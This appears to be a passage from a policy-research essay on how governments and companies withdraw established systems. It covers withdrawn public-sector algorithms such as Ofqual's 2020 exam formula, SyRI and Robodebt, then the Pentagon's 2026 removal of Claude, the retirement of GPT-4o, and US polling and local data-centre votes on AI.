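How much AI would save on replacing an old system depends on how much of the cost is code. Suppose a new system costs £100 million, of which £30 million goes on writing and testing code. The rest pays for moving records, training staff, agreeing on what the system should do, and running it alongside the old one for a year. If AI cut the cost of the code by 90 per cent, the total would fall to £73 million. That is a large saving, but it would not make a hard decision easy. AI could also cut some of the other costs, especially the cost of finding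 out what the old system does.

The Post Office's experience in 2026 points to the same obstacles. AI coding tools were already very capable when it was choosing suppliers for Horizon's successor, but it still expected to run Horizon until the new system had been configured, tested and introduced in phases. The reasons it gave for not changing supplier quickly included the need to move data, transfer know-how and keep branches open. Better code generation would help with some of that, but it would not have given the Post Office the rights to Fujitsu's software. It also would not have helped much with replacing Classic FICO, because two approved replacements already existed in 2022.

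AI also makes old systems easier to keep. A state that can no longer find COBOL programmers might use an AI agent to maintain its code, which would remove one of the strongest reasons to replace it. If an agent instead writes a replacement and no employee learns how it works, the state will depend on its AI supplier as much as it once depended on a few retired programmers.

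## Public-sector algorithms that were withdrawn

Unlike Horizon, some government systems did not last. England dropped one algorithm four days after it first affected anyone. Many of the withdrawn systems were fairly simple formulas or sets of rules that few people would call AI today.

### Sixty-one cancelled systems

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, collected 61 cases in which a government had paused, cancelled or banned an automated system. They asked researchers and campaigners in several countries for examples, and searched news reports and official documents for more, mostly in 2020. Thirty-three of the cases were in North America, 10 in the United Kingdom, 11 elsewhere in Europe, and 7 in Australia and New Zealand. Just over half were in policing and justice, and another 12 involved benefit fraud.

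Governments had put the system into regular use in only 31 of the 61 cases. In another 12, they ended it during development or after a pilot. The remaining 18 were bans or moratoriums, largely on facial recognition. These are poor evidence about reversing a deployment, because the police in those places may never have used the technology.

Redden and colleagues also counted the factors behind each decision:

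| Factor | Cases |
|---|---|
| Doubts within government about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical official review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Supplier withdrew the system | 3 |

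The counts add up to 147, so a typical case had two or three factors. The most common was that officials or politicians doubted whether the system worked, which suggests that agencies don't always defend what they have bought. But some of these doubts may have been convenient, since an agency facing a lawsuit would probably rather say that its software performed badly than admit to breaking the law.

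The 19 legal actions include nine city council votes for bans. Only ten involved a court challenge, and eight of those succeeded. That success rate is high, but a list of cancelled systems leaves out most systems that survived a lawsuit. The count of media investigations has a similar problem, because Redden and colleagues found many of their cases through news reports and could easily have missed an agency that let a contract lapse without announcing it.

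### How campaigns against an algorithm proceed

In *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues studied 40 systems that people had campaigned against, including some run by companies. Of these, 24 had each been abandoned by at least one organisation, and the other 16 were still in use.

Johnson and colleagues describe six phases, which can overlap or repeat. In *discovery*, people learn that a system exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh, for example, tried out predictive policing for more than a year before a report made it public. *Diagnosis* is the search for evidence. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers got home-care nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients, to estimate how a proposed formula for allocating care would affect them. *Dissemination* brings in a wider public, and in the *dialogue* that follows, the system's owner often begins by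 denying the problem. Then comes a *decision* to repair, keep or abandon the system. The last phase is *death*, although an algorithm can persist after it.

In 2020, the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a program that predicted where crime would happen. Its maker renamed itself Geolitica and kept selling to other cities. Another police technology company, SoundThinking, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property in 2023 and still maintains versions of the software. Johnson and colleagues count PredPol as abandoned because at least one police force dropped it.

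Most owners in the study who abandoned a system did so by choice. Forcing owners to abandon one through the courts was slow and expensive, often taking years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to get a settlement over a formula that had cut home care. Products that people used directly were withdrawn faster than government systems, whose subjects often didn't know an algorithm was involved. A stand-alone chatbot was also easier to drop than a system that other work relied on. After courts ruled against care formulas, officials had to quickly find another way to allocate care, such as training human assessors.

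Neither study can show how often governments reverse a deployment. Redden and colleagues found 31 systems that governments had stopped using, which would be 31 per cent of the total if those governments had deployed 100 systems, but about 1 per cent if they had deployed 3,000. Nobody knows the total, because most governments publish no register of the systems they use. The political scientists who estimated how often US spending programmes end had an official catalogue to count from. In Johnson and colleagues' sample, 24 of 40 systems were abandoned, but this doesn't give an overall rate either, because they picked only cases with a campaign and plenty of documents.

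### England's exam grades

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, England cancelled its exams. Each school instead submitted the grade it thought each student would have got, and ranked its students in every subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then used a formula that relied heavily on each school's past results to make grades comparable between schools. If nobody at a school had got the top grade in chemistry for several years, its best chemistry student would probably not get it in 2020 either.

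On 12 August, the day before students received their A-level results, Ofqual's *Response to the Secretary of State's announcement of 12 August 2020* (2020) defended the method as the fairest available. Nearly 40 per cent of A-level grades were lower than those schools had submitted, and students protested in the streets. On 17 August the government dropped the formula and accepted teachers' assessments, although the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had earlier said that relying on them "degrades every single exam result". The government's announcement, *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*, attributed the decision to "too many inconsistent and unfair outcomes". Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had already changed course, as Lough (2020) notes in *U-turn will mean A-level and GCSE teacher grades stand*.

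The government could act within days because the exam boards already had a teacher's grade for every student. It also let students keep the formula's grade where that was higher, according to *Coronavirus COVID-19 cancellation of GCSEs, AS and A levels in 2020*. No student's grade fell, so students had no reason to oppose the reversal. Universities bore much of the burden, because many more applicants now met the conditions of their offers.

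England did not use the formula again. When it cancelled exams again in 2021, it used teachers' grades without a formula, and exams returned in 2022. Examiners still use statistics to set grade boundaries, as they did before the pandemic, but for papers that students have sat.

### SyRI

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, let Dutch agencies look for fraud by combining their records on people, including data on work, taxes, housing and benefits. A risk model gave a person or address points for each suspicious sign, with more points for rarer signs. Analysts then checked the cases that scored above a threshold and reported those they thought worth investigating. The Dutch parliament passed the law behind SyRI with no votes against, according to Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory*.

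Civil rights groups sued in March 2018, and a trade union federation joined them. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (5 February 2020), The Hague District Court held that the law did not protect private life well enough. The state had not disclosed how the model worked or how it was validated, so the judges could not check whether it discriminated. The court expected the state to show that its safeguards were sufficient, so the secrecy counted against it, whereas a lack of information usually favours the existing system.

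SyRI was also easy to give up. Agencies had started only five projects under the law, all in neighbourhoods they considered problem areas, and DutchNews.nl (2019) reported that it was unclear whether the system had found any fraud in four areas where they had used it. In April 2020 Tamara van Ark, the state secretary for social affairs, told parliament that the government would not appeal, partly because SyRI had not proved effective. She added in her letter (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid*, 2020) that no projects were running and no agency had asked for a new one in some time.

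Van Ark also wanted to develop a new instrument with the agencies that had used SyRI, and said that their joint anti-fraud work should continue. The agencies had worked together in the National Intervention Teams Steering Group since 2003, long before the SyRI law. The court had left in force the more general legal article that let them exchange data. It had also refused to order the state to publish its risk models or destroy all the data it had collected.

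Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction*, an investigation with the Dutch radio programme Argos, found that very similar profiling had continued in dozens of low-income neighbourhoods. The steering group's projects drew on data about water and electricity use, debts, cars and relationships. Some also used a risk model that had played a part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. Legal experts the journalists consulted, including members of the coalition that had sued, considered the profiling a slightly adapted SyRI.

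Johnson and colleagues seem to confuse SyRI with that scandal, since they write that the system the court stopped had falsely accused thousands of people. The judgment describes no such accusations. This matters because the court stopped SyRI even though no large group of victims had been identified.

After the investigation, the social affairs minister ordered a review of the steering group. Pro Facto's *Privacy en non-discriminatie bij samenwerking in de Landelijke Stuurgroep Interventieteams* (2024) found that the group paid a lot of attention to privacy but had too few measures against discrimination. An internal note, Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Naamswijziging en nieuwe koers Landelijke Stuurgroep Interventieteams* (2025), suggests that by February 2025 the ministry was planning to replace the neighbourhood approach with projects on particular themes. If so, the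 neighbourhood approach continued for about five years after the court's ruling.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and honestly claimed benefits for the other half. Their tax records would show A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Robodebt would apply that average to every fortnight on benefits, and the government would demand money back. People who disagreed had to prove their real earnings, often with payslips that were several years old.

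The scheme ran for nearly four years, even though, as Redden and colleagues describe, reviews, news reports and campaigners had made its failures clear. The government had already included the expected savings in its budget, which gave ministers a reason to continue it. The government stopped relying on averaged income in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court. Lawyers filed a class action the same month.

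The repayments took much longer. According to The Conversation, the government agreed in 2020 to repay A$751 million in unlawfully collected debts, plus A$112 million in interest. A public inquiry then uncovered new evidence, and the victims' lawyers appealed against the settlement. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026. Some people will not be paid until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. Reuters' *Australia agrees to record $309m payout to victims* (2025) puts the total cost of repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion, which presumably includes debts that the government cancelled before people paid them.

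Johnson and colleagues found that in most cases where an algorithm was abandoned, its owner switched it off but did not reconsider its past decisions.

Australia replaced income averaging with payroll data. Since December 2020, the benefits agency has filled in part of people's income reports from records that employers send to the tax office each payday. The government still compares benefits with income automatically, but it can now see when someone earned the money. Debts based only on averaged yearly income do not seem to have returned.

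### Facial-recognition limits that did not last

Governments can also reverse restrictions. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition unless the state legislature specifically authorised it. A year later, legislators gave police general permission to use it for a list of purposes, such as identifying a suspect, if the software had done well enough in federal accuracy tests. Police organisations supported the change.

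New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020. As killings rose, Mayor LaToya Cantrell and the police department asked to use it again, and in July 2022 the city council allowed it in investigations of violent crime. Both places kept some conditions on its use.

This is self-undermining feedback against a restriction. A ban on facial recognition imposes a visible loss on the police, who are already organised and whom legislators routinely consult about crime. Johnson and colleagues report that police unions and conservative groups have lobbied against such bans elsewhere in the United States. Most of the people a ban protects never find out, because the false matches that would have affected them don't happen.

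Rising crime may have been enough to change legislators' minds without lobbying. Software makers could also point to better accuracy, which answered one of the original objections, though not the objection to surveillance.

### Five points of comparison

| | Exam formula | SyRI | Robodebt | Facial-recognition limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at reversal | Four days after A-level results | Six years under its own law | Nearly four years | One year in Virginia, 19 months in New Orleans |
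| Fallback | A teacher's grade for every student | Each agency's ordinary checks | Checks by staff | Permission to use it, with conditions |
| Organised losers | Students, all on the same day | Few known victims, but civil rights groups sued | Hundreds of thousands of scattered people, later a class action | Police |
| Who could end it | Ministers and the regulator | Courts and parliament | Courts and ministers | State legislature or city council |
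| Who held the data | Schools and exam boards | Government agencies | Government agencies | Police, other agencies and vendors |

The comparison that makes age look important in this table is partly circular, because any system that a government drops after four days is young when it ends. Neither study has the data for a fairer test, which would follow many systems from the start and check whether a six-year-old system is less likely to end in the following year than a one-year-old one.

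There is better evidence that a working fallback helps governments withdraw an algorithm. England had a complete set of alternative grades, whereas US states that could no longer use their care formulas had to find another way to assess people who still needed care. But a fallback doesn't guarantee a quick withdrawal. Australia could have stopped sending automated debt letters at any time without interrupting anyone's benefits, but it took nearly four years to do so.

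The difference between England and Australia probably has more to do with the people who lost out. English students got their results on the same morning, knew that a formula had produced them, and could compare them with their classmates' grades. Their parents and teachers were just as angry, and university places depended on a quick answer. Robodebt's victims received letters at different times, and many assumed they had made a mistake. This fits Arnold's account of when the public reacts to a policy. SyRI is an exception because a few organisations with a good legal argument ended it without a mass movement.

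Courts matter most where the people affected are few, poor or unaware of the system. But they work slowly and rule only on the law being challenged. The court in The Hague struck down two sets of provisions almost two years after the summons, and the agencies continued under a third set.

Public bodies held the data in all three withdrawn systems, so these cases can't show whether private ownership would have made withdrawal harder. The Post Office's dependence on Fujitsu suggests it would. Public ownership made it easier for a system like SyRI to return, because the agencies still had the records, the staff who knew how to combine them, and a legal right to share them.

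## Attempts in 2025 and 2026 to retire or ban AI models already in use

Two more recent withdrawals involved models owned by private companies. The US military spent about seven months of 2026 removing Claude, Anthropic's language model, because the company would not loosen its terms of use. OpenAI took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it within a day, and retired it from ChatGPT six months later.

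### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the relationship grew. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the government.

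Anthropic let the military use Claude for work such as foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. The company could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop it.

In autumn 2025 the department asked for terms that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. The department replied that the government, not a supplier, decides how the military fights. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time if they wanted an exception. Having to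 do that during an operation would be a real problem even for a military that agreed with the limits.

The department had accepted such limits for about two years, and when it wanted different ones, it could not easily stop using Claude. An official conceded in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government work. Claude had been the first model on the military's classified networks, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were still available only on unclassified ones. A day later, a senior official said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) that disentangling from Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass" and promised to punish the company for it.

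On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that he threatened either to declare the company a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude on his terms. The supply chain risk label is meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential. Hegseth appears to have been bargaining for a new contract because he disliked the existing one but still needed Claude.

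### Seven months to remove one model

After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during that time. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. In early March the Pentagon told its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days.

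Some civilian agencies needed far less time. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of the order, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week. The Pentagon was calling the company a threat while requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, and Anthropic's lawyers raised this contradiction in court.

In March, Air Force Times (2026) published a Reuters report on what military staff and contractors thought of the order. Many considered Claude better than the alternatives, and one contractor said Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some officials had gone back to searching data by hand in Microsoft Excel. Developers stood to lose AI agents they had built to sift through large amounts of information.

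Replacing Claude was harder where other software relied on it. Palantir's Maven Smart System helps the military analyse intelligence and choose targets. Its prompts and automated workflows were built with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so Palantir would have to connect a different model and rebuild parts of the software. The Pentagon had allowed six months, but Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, said that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

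Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in June that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. By September, Michael said about 90 per cent of classified work had moved, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). He said the Maven work had moved months earlier. On 6 October a Korean article, 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), cited the BBC as reporting that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The Pentagon had planned to finish the move by the end of August, but Claude was in too many systems.

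The removal therefore ran about five weeks late but took much less time than Saunders had feared. Part of the delay may have had little to do with technology. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were deliberately replacing Claude slowly because they were still using it to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to go slowly, betting on a settlement before the deadline. The removal date also does not show how well the replacements work. Michael said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either, but he also wrote the memo justifying the ban.

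Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, doubt that the military has found an adequate replacement for Claude or fully stopped using it. But the main reports they link to on the difficulty of removing Claude date from March, when the work had barely begun. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the military's performance before and after the change, so how much harm the switch has done is still largely a matter of opinion.

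The contract limited what the Pentagon could do with Claude, and the Pentagon had to accept those limits for as long as it depended on the model. People who want limits on autonomous weapons may be glad that a supplier had this much leverage, but such limits are fragile if they exist only in one company's terms. OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to lift their ordinary guardrails for the Pentagon's unclassified work, so it had other suppliers to turn to.

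### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different supply chain laws. Lin heard one case in San Francisco, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the other. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* gives the history of the second case.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
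|---|---|---|
| 26 March | San Francisco | Blocked the orders for the time being |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the second law |
| 27 August | San Francisco | Found that the orders were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation by two votes to one |

Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Lin found no evidence that it could. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, Anthropic cannot access it, and the department tests every new version before using it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, and based its case on its distrust of the company.

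The D.C. Circuit's majority was more willing to accept that judgement. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use as a security risk. At the May hearing, the two judges who later formed the majority had stressed how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The models that replaced Claude are also unpredictable, so the case against Claude depends mostly on trust. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

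The courts disagreed about the designation, but neither required the Pentagon to keep Claude. Even Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, wrote that the department was free to choose its supplier. Her rulings protected the company from a government-wide ban and from losing unrelated business with military contractors. In April the D.C. Circuit had also been reluctant to manage the military's wartime AI procurement when the competing harm was one company's financial loss.

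Civilian agencies could meanwhile return to Claude. AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reports that after the March ruling the administration took steps to let government employees and contractors continue using it. Lin's order mentions April news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. The ban was evidently applied inconsistently, even within the Defense Department, which had asked for it.

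A week after Lin's August ruling, Michael insisted that the designation still applied to the department and its contractors (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling threatened every defence contractor (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree. The court had not yet decided, so the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic remained in force.

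### GPT-4o's return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), only paying subscribers got GPT-4o back.

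The protesters had different reasons for objecting. OpenAI (2026) writes that some subscribers needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to the new model, which is a temporary difficulty. Others liked talking to GPT-4o, and for them GPT-5 was a poor substitute however well it performed.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did. Nairametrics (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that "only 0.1% of users" still chose the model each day.

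That figure understates GPT-4o's share among subscribers, the only users who could choose it. Suppose 100 million people use ChatGPT on a given day and 5 million of them pay. If 100,000 people choose GPT-4o, they are 0.1 per cent of all users but 2 per cent of subscribers. GPT-5 had also become the default, so people who preferred GPT-4o had to select it. They were still a small minority, but they had delayed the withdrawal by half a year.

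OpenAI handled the second attempt differently, giving two weeks' notice and saying that improvements in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had made the retirement possible. It kept responding to complaints about style afterwards. According to OpenAI's release notes, the GPT-5.3 Instant update reflected user feedback on tone, relevance and conversational flow. The company also eased the change for organisations with a setting, described in *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, that keeps selected older models available for a limited time after a new one arrives.

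Any of these changes might explain why the second attempt succeeded, or most users may have got used to GPT-5. Some remained unhappy, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people trying to recreate the model. That was probably easier because developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

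Chatbot users reacted quickly but could not keep the model available indefinitely, as policy feedback theory would predict. Their protest is weaker evidence of how they would treat a government, because OpenAI's customers could cancel their subscriptions the same day, whereas voters usually have to wait for an election.

A regulator should also be careful about treating such a protest as a measure of harm. The Decoder describes GPT-4o's style as people-pleasing, and some users had grown attached to the model. If a government banned a chatbot for flattering people too much, the users it had affected most might object the loudest. They would be in real distress and would deserve a careful transition, but their distress would not show that the ban was wrong.

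### Leaving a supplier and leaving AI

A customer wanted to get rid of Claude, while OpenAI wanted to retire its own model, GPT-4o. Neither maker fought to keep its model in use. Anthropic sued over the designation and the wider ban, but it had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Fujitsu, by contrast, held the rights to the software that the Post Office needed to replace. A regulator who ordered a profitable model off the market against the wishes of both its maker and its users would probably face much more resistance than there was in the Claude or GPT-4o case.

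Each removal took between six and eight months from the first attempt, but for different reasons. Trump had given the Pentagon a six-month deadline, whereas OpenAI could have removed GPT-4o permanently in August 2025 if it had been willing to lose some customers. As with the cancelled government algorithms, two well-publicised cases cannot show how often withdrawals succeed.

Both the Pentagon and OpenAI could offer people another capable model, which makes withdrawing one much less disruptive. Suppose 100 analysts with an AI model can do work that would take 150 analysts without one. If their agency switches to a model that gives them only 90 per cent of the benefit, they can do the work of 145, leaving the agency five analysts short. If it gives up AI altogether, it is 50 short. The agency would also have to pay for the switch, as Palantir did when it rebuilt parts of Maven, but that is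 mostly a one-off expense.

Competition between AI companies makes it even easier to drop a model. In February an official thought Anthropic's rivals were behind, and by September Michael was praising them. He concluded that the Pentagon should never have relied on a single model, since any supplier might fall behind. An agency that already has two or three approved models can switch away from one much faster, as programmers did when they went back to an older Claude model after losing Fable 5.

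The Pentagon reduced its dependence on Anthropic but not on AI. While removing Claude, it added other models to GenAI.mil, its platform for staff. One official told Vincent that employees had to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it into the office. Another said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. But that official attributed the difference to GenAI.mil's restrictions, which kept staff from building agents or connecting AI to their email, and wanted the department to go further with AI.

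The department also still relies on Palantir. Toh and Mullins point out that the company owns Maven Smart System, although taxpayers paid for its development, and they see this as part of the long history of military outsourcing. Google left the original Maven project in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir took over. The Pentagon has now replaced both the main contractor and the language model, but it kept using commercial AI to help choose targets after each change.

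Switching suppliers works only when the problem is specific to one of them. If a regulator found a security flaw shared by every leading language model, or decided that no model should help choose military targets, the military would need enough people who could do the work without AI. Its move from Claude to ChatGPT and Grok did not require it to keep those people.

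## Polls, lobbying and elections since AI came into wide use

A law restricting AI would affect far more people than a change of models at the Pentagon, which officials could make without consulting voters. Many of those people now use AI. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51 to 38 per cent between April and November 2025, while the share who used it daily rose from 14 to 21 per cent.

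If using AI made people support it, much as receiving Social Security made pensioners defend Social Security, opinion should have improved as use spread. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel:

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
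| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, when far more people had heard of chatbots than relied on them. It then barely changed for three years while use grew. News and public warnings therefore probably worried people more than their own experience with AI did, but that experience doesn't seem to have reassured them much.

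### What the polls agree on

A single poll can mislead because people answer differently when the wording changes. Roser (2026) therefore compared five American surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, written for the research site Our World in Data. He left out polls that anyone can sign up for, since volunteers may differ greatly from the public.

In all five surveys, more people were negative than positive about AI, but the wording of the questions affected the results. In Pew's survey, which offers a middle answer, 9 per cent were mainly excited. In Quinnipiac's, 34 per cent expected AI to do more good than harm and 55 per cent expected more harm. Strong opinions were mostly negative. In the Ipsos survey, 17 per cent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 per cent called it "extremely good".

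AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64 per cent of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

Americans are unusually negative about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. In Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

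Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, notes that the more fearful countries in Gallup's data tended to be wealthy and have many daily AI users. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that using AI reliably makes people view it more favorably. But it doesn't show that using AI makes people afraid of it, because rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways.

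### Whether using AI changes people's minds

Within the United States, people who use AI a lot do think better of it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) gives these results from February and March 2026, when it asked about AI's effect on the country:

| Respondents | Expect a positive effect | Expect a negative effect |
|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 11% | 46% |
| Light users | 15% | 47% |
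| Heavy users | 23% | 34% |

In March, YouGov (2026) found that 62 per cent of people who had seen AI used but had never used it themselves expected it to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47 per cent of all Americans.

This could happen even if using AI never changed anyone's opinion, because people who like AI are more likely to start using it. Suppose 20 people in a town of 100 use AI, and 10 of them like it, as do 8 of the 80 non-users. Local employers then require 40 of the non-users to use it, and nobody changes their mind. If those 40 are typical of the non-users, 4 of them like AI. The town now has 60 users, of whom 14, or 23 per cent, like AI, compared with 10 per cent of the remaining non-users. Users are still more supportive than non-users, but the number of people in the town who like AI is still 18.

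In Gallup (2026), 47 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 29 said AI does more harm than good, up from 36 per cent a year earlier. This was the largest rise of any age group. Familiarity with AI rose in every age group over the same period. Young people may have seen more of AI's faults, or they may be more worried about finding a first job, but the poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

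No trial or panel study seems to have tested whether using AI changes support for regulating it. A trial could do so by giving a free AI subscription to a random half of a group of non-users and asking everyone a year later about a particular rule, such as mandatory testing of new models. A panel study, which questions the same people again after some of them have started using AI, would provide weaker but still useful evidence.

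*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) used a June 2023 survey of 1,506 people in Germany to work out which attitudes depend on which others. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's politics and on whether they thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. The study can't show whether using AI changes that support, because its measures of exposure covered activities such as following AI in the news and discussing it with friends, but not using it. It also assumed that attitudes don't influence exposure, which rules out the possibility that people seek out AI because they already like it.

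### Wanting rules and giving up a tool

More happy users would not necessarily mean more opposition to regulation, because people can like AI and still want the government to regulate it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65 per cent of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. Even among those who expected AI to be very good for the country, 43 per cent agreed, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*.

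*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) tested what kind of AI regulation people want. In December 2025, the researchers showed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US pairs of invented proposals and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. These features varied independently, so the researchers could isolate the effect of each.

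People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. That was about four times the effect of either of the proposals' other two features. People who expected AI to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly. People who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulation in general, though one would expect them to be less supportive if familiarity alone made people defend AI.

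Each proposal was for some kind of regulation, though, and nobody in the experiment had to give anything up. A person may tell a pollster that safety matters more than innovation and still be furious when a favourite chatbot disappears, as some GPT-4o users were. Polls about regulation in general are a poor guide to what would happen after a ban on a product people use every day.

### Local votes on data centres

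Opposition to AI has so far been most effective against data centres. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that on 3 November 2026, voters opposed them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across 10 states. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

The 40 successful measures varied in strictness. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, put conditions on large data centres that want tax breaks. Other places voted for moratoriums, which halt construction for a time. Some measures responded to projects already under way, but the 40 measures did not necessarily block 40 projects.

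Measures also tend to reach the ballot in places where opponents have already organised, so the local results exaggerate how hostile a typical town is. Still, a Gallup survey in May, cited in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), found that seven in ten Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their own community.

Arnold's account of when the public reacts to a policy explains this well. Residents can see a data centre, and they know which company wants to build it and which officials can refuse permission. They also live near one another and vote in the same local elections.

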